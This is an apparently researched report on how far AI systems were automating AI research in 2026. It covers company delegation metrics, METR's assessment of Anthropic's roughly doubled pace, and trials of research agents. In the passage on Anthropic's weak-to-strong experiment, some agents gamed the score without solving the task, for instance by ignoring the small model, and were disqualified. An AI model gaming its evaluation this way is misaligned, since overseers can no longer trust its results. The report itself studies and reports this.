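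Google DeepMind uses a stricter measure of delegation: the share of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to the code) that its staff hand over entirely to an agent. That share rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote over 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of the changes, and they reviewed all of them before release.

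### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal.

The goal also seems to have become easier since the spring. In March, Will Douglas Heaven's MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* described the planned intern as autonomous and able to handle tasks of a few days, according to a summary of the article. The September definition still mentions tasks of a few days, but a person now directs the work. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives the "autonomous" version a 43% chance, mainly because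 it isn't clear that OpenAI's announcement satisfies it.

OpenAI's data on individual tasks suggest that human direction matters. The company grouped the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need for them, and had an AI classifier judge whether each one succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Counting the failed tasks as well, the share that agents finished without help is even smaller. If agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks (an invented number), they would have finished fewer than 30 without help. OpenAI also left out tasks where the classifier couldn't tell what had happened, which may include many of the more open-ended ones.

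However, the figure doesn't show how much work people still had to do, because an intervention could be anything from answering a quick question to rescuing a project that had gone badly wrong. An AI that needed one question answered during a day's work could still have saved someone most of a day.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday is easier to misread. It measures the total time that agents spend running, but Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns that it sounds like three extra researchers for every human one. With eight-hour workdays, it comes to about 25 hours of agent time per human workday. A researcher could reach that by leaving one agent running around the clock or running three at once during office hours. Hours that an agent spends on a bad idea add as much to the total as hours spent solving the problem.

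The average also hides large differences between people. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. A minority of heavy users therefore probably accounts for much of the 3.1. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build the research infrastructure as researchers.

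Still, usage has grown quickly. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also has far more chips now.

Some of the best evidence that AI really helps comes from requests for technical support at OpenAI. Researchers have been posting fewer of them on one of the main internal channels, and the company doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. People don't usually stop asking colleagues for help unless they can get it somewhere else. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's rating or on anyone's estimate of their own productivity, though it covers only troubleshooting.

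High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities, but the share would be small even if agents made important decisions, because cancelling a project takes a few words and carrying one out takes thousands of lines of code.

### One piece of work under each measure

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model has stopped improving. The agent runs for 16 hours and writes 900 lines of code. The researcher corrects the agent's approach twice, writes another 100 lines, and merges everything as a single change.

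AI did 90% of this work measured by lines of code, and contributed two agent-workdays measured by running time. It would be a success that needed intervention in OpenAI's task data, and it would be left out of Google's count of fully delegated changes. On Anthropic's index it might be rated AL4 because the agent did most of the task, or AL3 because the researcher supervised it closely. It would count towards the 26% only if it were rated AL4.

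So Anthropic's higher figure (80%, against Google's 75%) doesn't show that Claude does more of Anthropic's work than Gemini does of Google's. Google's April figure also covers engineers who maintain a search engine, an email service and much else that has little to do with building AI models. The two figures come from different months, and Anthropic's index rose so much between February and August that a gap of a few months could matter more than any real difference between the companies.

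Comparing a company's figure with its own earlier one is safer, as long as the method stays the same. But companies choose which numbers to release and when. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says nearly all the evidence on automated AI research depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Google's different accounts of self-improvement

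In October 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a discussion of the new Gemini 4 Argon model that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". He said researchers and the model now work "hand in hand" to make the next version. Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), an Indonesian news report, adds that Brin expected the team to be several models further on by the time the public saw the video.

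Later that month Pichai told the Big Technology Podcast that Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". He described loops of self-improvement in parts of model development, with agents and researchers working together, and expected this to continue into 2027. He and Brin don't really contradict each other, because Brin was talking about the beginning of the process and Pichai about the end. Both said that people were still involved.

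Google's published findings fit less well with the executives' enthusiasm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. According to the iXBT article, this conclusion was based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. People were still needed to choose directions, design experiments and diagnose training problems, and Argon solved only about half the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests.

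Google also tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. From April 2026 the score rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. The increase was about 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, meaning it could easily have been chance. With only a few months of data, the result can't rule out a real acceleration. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

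At the end of November, DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). This claim goes further than the October report. Google had released more models by then, so the situation may have changed, but a company trying to catch up with its rivals also has a reason to say it is speeding up. The October report deserves more weight until Google publishes a newer measurement.

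Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the process accelerates when a post-training team asks for a larger allowance of Argon instead of more chips. Chips are scarce, so a team that gives some up to run an AI researcher must think the AI is worth more than the experiments the team could have run on them. A record of such choices would be a better measure of the value of AI's work than a count of its lines of code.

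### From a share of tasks to a share of progress

Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks a month. Eighty are small, such as plotting results or fixing a script, and take an hour each. The other 20 are hard, such as working out why two experiments disagree, and take six hours each. The month's work takes

$$80 \times 1 + 20 \times 6 = 200 \text{ hours}.$$

Now an agent does all 80 of the small tasks. The researcher spends 15 minutes on each one, explaining what is needed and checking the result, which comes to 20 hours. The hard tasks still take 120 hours. The month's work takes 140 hours instead of 200, so AI does 80% of the tasks but saves only 30% of the time. The researcher does the same mix of work about 1.4 times as fast ($200/140$). By Amdahl's law, the limit would be about 1.7 times as fast ($200/120$), even if the small tasks took none of the researcher's time.

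The share can also rise while the benefit to the original work falls. Because small tasks now take so little effort, the researcher might give the agent another 100 the next month, mostly charts and tools that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now does 180 of 200 tasks, or 90%. But explaining and checking those 180 tasks takes 45 hours, so the month's work takes 165 hours instead of 140. The additional charts and tools may be worth the extra 25 hours, but the rise from 80% to 90% doesn't show whether they are.

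The hard tasks took up 60% of the researcher's time at the start and 86% after the agent took over the original 80 small ones. OpenAI expects the same in its laboratory, where the tasks that are hardest to automate would take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. If those tasks also matter most for the next model, a company could automate a large share of its work and still make only modest progress. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found AI still unable to make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

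But the hours saved can also understate how much AI helps. When the upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude's fix saved one engineer about two days. It also spared everyone whose jobs were crashing a wait of the same length, and put their chips back to useful work sooner. A tiny share of the work can hold up a whole laboratory, and finishing it quickly is then worth far more than the time it saves one person.

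## Whether AI is making development faster

AI can save researchers a lot of time without making models improve any faster, for example if they all have to wait for the same chips. The best evidence that models are improving faster is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. METR saw far more of the company's data than outsiders usually do, although Anthropic removed much of the strongest evidence from the public version of the assessment. But METR studied only one company, and its conclusion covers only tasks that are easy to grade.

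### What METR examined

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether the company's capabilities were growing faster and, if so, how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, with samples of the tasks. They also saw how much computing power went into training, how the efficiency of the company's methods had changed over the years, how many people it employed and which staff it credited with particular advances. METR held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, according to the blog thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length. The interviews left out the most sensitive subjects, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

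Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, analysed some of it and commented on the work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring how much AI speeds up development, but their involvement means that METR did not do all of the analysis independently. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

METR had reasons to doubt that it would find a large acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so development would normally speed up that much only with a very large increase in something else. Its team still disagrees about how to interpret the evidence, but most of those who worked on the project now think Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled.

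### How the pace changed

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. A year at this pace would bring about as much progress as 23 months at the earlier rate.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It is wide because a company finishes only a handful of models in a year, so one unusually good model can change the slope a lot. The interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index itself is misleading. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" the old rate draws on the interviews and other internal data, and is less precise. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. A year would bring about 16 months of ordinary progress if the figure were 1.3, and three years of it if the figure were 3.

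Part of the rise came in one jump. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in the spring of 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score did not show how good the company's best models had become, though some readers concluded from it that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research.

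A one-time jump can speed up progress for a year without causing a lasting acceleration. If a company that normally gains 14 points a year gets a one-off gain of 6 more, its pace that year is about 1.4 times the usual one, and the next year it returns to normal. For the acceleration to last, later models have to rise further and further above the old trend line.

Anthropic's public models alone would fit either explanation, as thezvi acknowledges, but the unreleased ones make a one-off jump much less plausible. The Indian Express reports that METR saw results for three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card (the technical report that comes with a model) for Haiku 5.5 because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la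 IA* (2026).

Anthropic's other statements had been more cautious. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. It was less sure in a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

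In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, but the company still did not see a sustained doubling caused by AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's figure of 1.9, which includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's best guess, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$).

### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

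METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has used more computing power for training every year, but that growth also contributed to the old trend. Training compute could explain a faster trend only if its growth had sped up, and METR's data showed that this was not the cause.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a tenfold gain in effective computing power adds about 15 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's index works similarly, a rough calculation suggests that going from 14 points a year to almost 27 would require the yearly growth factor in effective computing power to be about seven times as large. A company whose training compute had been growing fourfold a year would have had to switch to about 28-fold growth, which METR would almost certainly have noticed.

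Other causes are still possible, such as more staff, more chips for experiments or an unusually good idea, so METR's case for AI as the cause is weaker than its case against training compute. Infobae reports the 80% figure along with METR's warning that it is very uncertain. The firmer conclusion is only that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

The 80% also applies only to the pace in October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. The Mythos Preview jump seems to have been partly one of these other causes. Anthropic interviewed the people behind that model's advances and concluded that the AI of the time had not helped them significantly. This is Anthropic's most direct evidence, but the company also calls it the hardest to support in public, because the details are sensitive.

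Computing power may not explain why Mythos Preview was so far above the trend in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, discusses Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used about $10^{27}$ operations to train it, which is roughly what the long-term trend in training compute would predict.

By October, Anthropic's researchers were relying on AI much more, though mainly as an assistant. They told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make major contributions to training by itself, the journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

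METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no sign that Anthropic would run out of better methods, data, or computing power for training or experiments. This is one of its less certain findings, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. Even a year without bottlenecks wouldn't guarantee that the pace will keep rising, and METR concludes only that there is a significant risk of further acceleration.

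### Why the estimate could be wrong

The old trend may be a poor baseline. METR mentions reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If the index is now rising by 27 points a year, its pace is 1.9 times a baseline of 14 points a year, but only 1.5 times a baseline of 18.

An average over the past year could also understate the current pace. A company that worked at 1.5 times its old pace for six months and 2.3 times for the next six would average 1.9 times. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently. It also said that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, so an estimate based on the past year may soon be too low.

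Another problem is that the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check. Much of what researchers do is messier, and models may be improving at it more slowly. In one of the studies in METR's *Notes*, AI agents wrote changes to real software that passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. If models are learning to pass tests faster than they are learning to write acceptable code, the index overstates their progress.

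But the AECI can also understate progress. METR found that it had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. This can happen because small gains in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect how fast AI appears to be improving. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' scores in each field with their overall ECI. Nearly every generation did better in software than its overall score would suggest, and worse in mathematics. An index with more coding tasks would therefore make Claude look more capable, and if Claude has also improved most at coding, it would make the acceleration look larger.

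### Mixed signs from the rest of the industry

On Epoch AI's index, which covers the whole industry, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since September 2024 and nothing like a doubling. Google's index of its own models rose about 30% faster from April onward than before, but this could easily have been chance. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

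These results are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic. Epoch AI can only test models it has access to, so it would miss any gains in models that Anthropic keeps for itself. A company can also speed up without setting new industry records. If it starts 20 points behind the leader and gains 27 points a year while the leader gains 15, it will take 20 months to catch up. Until then, the best score in the industry will rise at the same rate as before.

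Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first appeared in late 2024, when AI was giving its developers far less help. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so it includes much of this earlier speed-up. The doubling since October 2025 comes on top of that.

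Customers pay for what models can do outside a test, but faster growth in AI companies' combined revenue doesn't necessarily mean that any one company is growing faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the combined growth rate rises as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has accelerated.

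### A test that models outgrew

METR's time horizon should be one of the best ways to detect an acceleration, because it measures seven years of models in the same unit, the time a person needs for the tasks a model can handle. METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could handle tasks that take a person about two seconds, while GPT-5 could handle tasks that take around three hours, or 5,400 times as long.

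For several years, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, found that it was now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. The acceleration is real, but it began before AI could do much research.

The same analysis predicted that the growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning as fast as they had been. When this training uses 1% of a company's computing power, the company can increase it tenfold and still use only 10%. Once it uses half, the company can at most double it without buying more chips. If much of the growth in time horizons came from this increase, that growth would have to slow unless something else, such as AI's help with research, made up the difference.

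The time horizon can no longer show which of these happened. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The test therefore stopped giving clear results in the spring of 2026, as AI was taking on a larger part of Anthropic's research.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

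There are few good measurements of how much AI speeds up development, and researchers' own estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster.

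AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% is now mainly of historical interest. The error in the programmers' own estimates is more relevant, because people still have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, around the time of METR's trial. They were different people doing different work, so they could have been right, but the trial is a good reason to doubt their estimate.

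METR (2026) ran a follow-up trial but found that such trials had become hard to run. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with these tasks, so leaving them out can hide its benefit. For example, if AI halves the time for four tasks out of ten and makes no difference to the rest, a trial without those four will find no benefit. METR therefore considers its result a likely lower bound on how much AI helps. The trial probably also missed the people who use AI most, whose experience would be closest to that of an Anthropic researcher.

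Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than the workers in METR's survey, and their answers have risen with each new model.

| Model they used | Who answered | How many times more they got done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users at Anthropic | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff in March 2026 | About 4 (median) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Staff in informal polls | About 6 (average) |
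| Best internal model in October 2026 | Staff in informal polls | About 12 (average) |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, in which one participant did not believe them. The mean is higher than the median because a few people gave very large answers. For example, if five people answered 1.5, 1.8, 2, 3 and 8, the median would be 2 and the mean would be 3.3. The Mythos Preview poll comes from gentic.news, and the last two figures come from the Slack polls that The Indian Express describes. Since the groups and questions differed, the rise from 2 to 12 is not a reliable trend.

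METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought, and even an accurate answer would describe one person's work rather than the whole company's progress. In May, METR raised similar objections to a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, criticising the small sample, the way Anthropic presented the survey and the coarse answer options.

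People report larger gains from AI when asked about speed than when asked about the value of their work. Workers in METR's survey said AI made them three times as fast, by the median answer, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents. They may benefit less from AI, or they may be more cautious after seeing the results of METR's trial.

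### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to avoid the problem with self-reports by starting from the measured eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's typical engineer merged each day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, his formula gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The uplift is above 2 if coding took more than a third of their time.

Kwa presents this as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa's result falls quickly if some of the extra code is padding or does something nobody needed.

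| How much the useful code grew | Uplift if coding took a quarter of the time | Uplift if coding took half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 |

One reader of Kwa's post on LessWrong objected that when code costs less to write, a team can test more product ideas and write far more code without getting many more good products. The same could happen in research if agents make it easy to build ten versions of an experiment when two would have been enough.

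Another objection is that coding may not be able to replace anything else researchers do. Amdahl's law would then limit the gain. If coding used to take half the time, AI could at most double the number of projects. The amount of code would also at most double, but Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so they must have changed how they work. Either they are using code to save thinking (with automatic checks, for example), in which case Kwa's estimate could be about right, or they are writing a lot of code of little value, in which case it would be much too high.

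### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up engineers would overstate how much it speeds up progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Part of the gap is because better methods account for only about 60% to 80% of progress. Most of the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

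The same reasoning makes it possible to compare METR's result with what people say about their own work. Take Greenblatt's rough estimate that the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55, and assume that better methods account for 80% of progress. If researchers get $U$ times as much done and nothing else changes, the overall pace becomes

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times U^{0.55}$$

times what it was.

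| Source of the estimate | Uplift | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, low end | 1.4 | 1.2 times |
| METR's survey, high end | 2 | 1.4 times |
| Kwa's formula with half the time on coding | 2.8 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's research staff in March 2026 | 4 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's informal polls in October 2026 | 12 | 3.3 times |

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In this calculation, that speedup requires an uplift of about 3.5, which is close to what Anthropic's research staff reported in March. An uplift of 12 would put the pace above the top of METR's range, so the October poll results are probably too high.

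But the match with the March poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exponent of 0.55 is a guess. If it were 0.7, an uplift of 2.7 would be enough, but if it were 0.4, the researchers would need an uplift of 5.7. The lower exponent would apply if a shortage of chips for experiments were holding them back, in which case choosing experiments better would help more than coding faster.

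## Whether AI can choose and judge research as well as carry it out

Research judgement is the ability to pick worthwhile questions and experiments and to tell when a direction has failed. As long as people have to supply this judgement, their speed limits how fast research can go. Suppose agents finish a project in a day, and a researcher needs half a day to read the results and decide what to try next. The researcher can steer only two projects a day, even if the agents become ten times faster.

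Agents have beaten experienced researchers at problems where a program can score each attempt. In the most careful test so far on open-ended questions, agents failed on both questions, but two is a very small sample.

### Questions with a score and questions without one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call research "outcome-gradable" when a measurement can show whether it has succeeded. Research on shortening a training run is outcome-gradable because anyone can time the run. Research on why a model deceives its users is open-ended, because nobody can say in advance exactly what a good answer would look like, and experts may disagree about whether a given answer is good.

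Older benchmarks mostly did not test whether AI could choose or judge research. RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning engineering problems under time limits. PaperBench (2025) tested whether AI could replicate published research, where someone had already shown that the idea was worth pursuing. Newer tests such as RSI Arena are much harder, but people still set the agents' goal.

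Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana AI submitted three to a 2025 workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But conference reviewing is partly random. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

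### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (summer 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

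They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate, before anyone knows the correct answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had $3,000 in credits to run itself, additional credits to rent chips, its own computer, and access to the open internet. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts.

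The authors rejected both results. David Africa gave the personality paper a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and called its choice of experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen gave the alarm paper a 1, objecting that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own initial ideas.

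The agents went wrong after those first ideas, when they dropped good ideas on weak evidence and then stuck with bad ones. The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, which it spent on a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist.

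The agents also had plenty of warning. Each could have a copy of itself review its drafts, seeing only the paper, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts found later, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both finished with more than half their credits unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

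To check that OpenClaw was not the cause, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found real data to work with, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

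### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are little evidence of how often agents fail. If agents could produce an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would fail on both attempts a quarter of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%.

The run records are more informative than the grades, because the same mistakes appeared in two earlier trial runs and in the GPT-5.6 Sol run. But all five runs used the same two questions. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced how they designed the test or read the records. They released the reviews and much of the other material so others can check.

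Two features of the test probably made the agents look worse. The agents had to submit a paper regardless of their results, so an agent with no good result had little choice but to write up a bad one. The test also could not use Claude Fable 5, the strongest model available to Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Opus 4.8 has since fallen well behind.

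The test is evidence that agents in mid-2026 could not reliably take over a research project from start to finish. It is much weaker evidence about how often they could do so, or about later models.

### Agents that outscored researchers

Anthropic's experiment on supervising a strong model with a weak one gave a very different result. A small model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find training methods that would make the larger model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. A score of 0 means the larger model performs no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as it would have with correct labels.

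Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 and the two researchers scored 0.23, but the agents worked 800 hours in total. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of that. The researchers also spent their time tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent their own and have them scored as often as they liked. Still, the agents finished in five days for about $18,000, so a company that could afford them would get its answer sooner.

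People also contributed some of the judgement by giving each agent a different, vague starting point. Wen and colleagues found that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

The methods did not always work on other tasks or models. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but the next best made the model worse at code. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the small model. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

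Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that having many ideas might make up for poor judgement about which are promising. It also warns that Anthropic chose the study's problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most safety problems do not.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and breaches of privacy. For each, agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and tested them on public benchmarks. The agents found improvements for all ten, closing 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

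The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the methods of six researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours and submitted their methods without seeing any results, while in one run the agents made over 150 attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of producing an excellent method, a single attempt would probably fail, but 150 independent attempts would produce at least one such method about 95% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{150}$). The agents could therefore have won even with worse judgement than the researchers. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison.

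Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same study. Agents may not need much guidance on a problem that people have already defined and learned to measure. The agents in the study mostly refined known methods, and 98% of their proposals on flattery used one published technique.

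Another trial came closer to AI building its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the benchmarks cover only failures people already know how to measure.

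### A test of experimental judgement

Both of Anthropic's studies tested judgement together with coding and persistence. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure judgement separately. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a small language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but another model, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with the same AI coder, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

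Two measures compare models with experts. The compute multiplier compares the chip time each needs to reach the same result. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares only the final results, on a scale where a deliberately naive attempt scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert in less than half the chip time (a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37) but ended only a little ahead (a performance multiplier of 1.14). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

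Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. At these rates, the compute multiplier would grow about 16-fold in a year and the performance multiplier about 1.8-fold.

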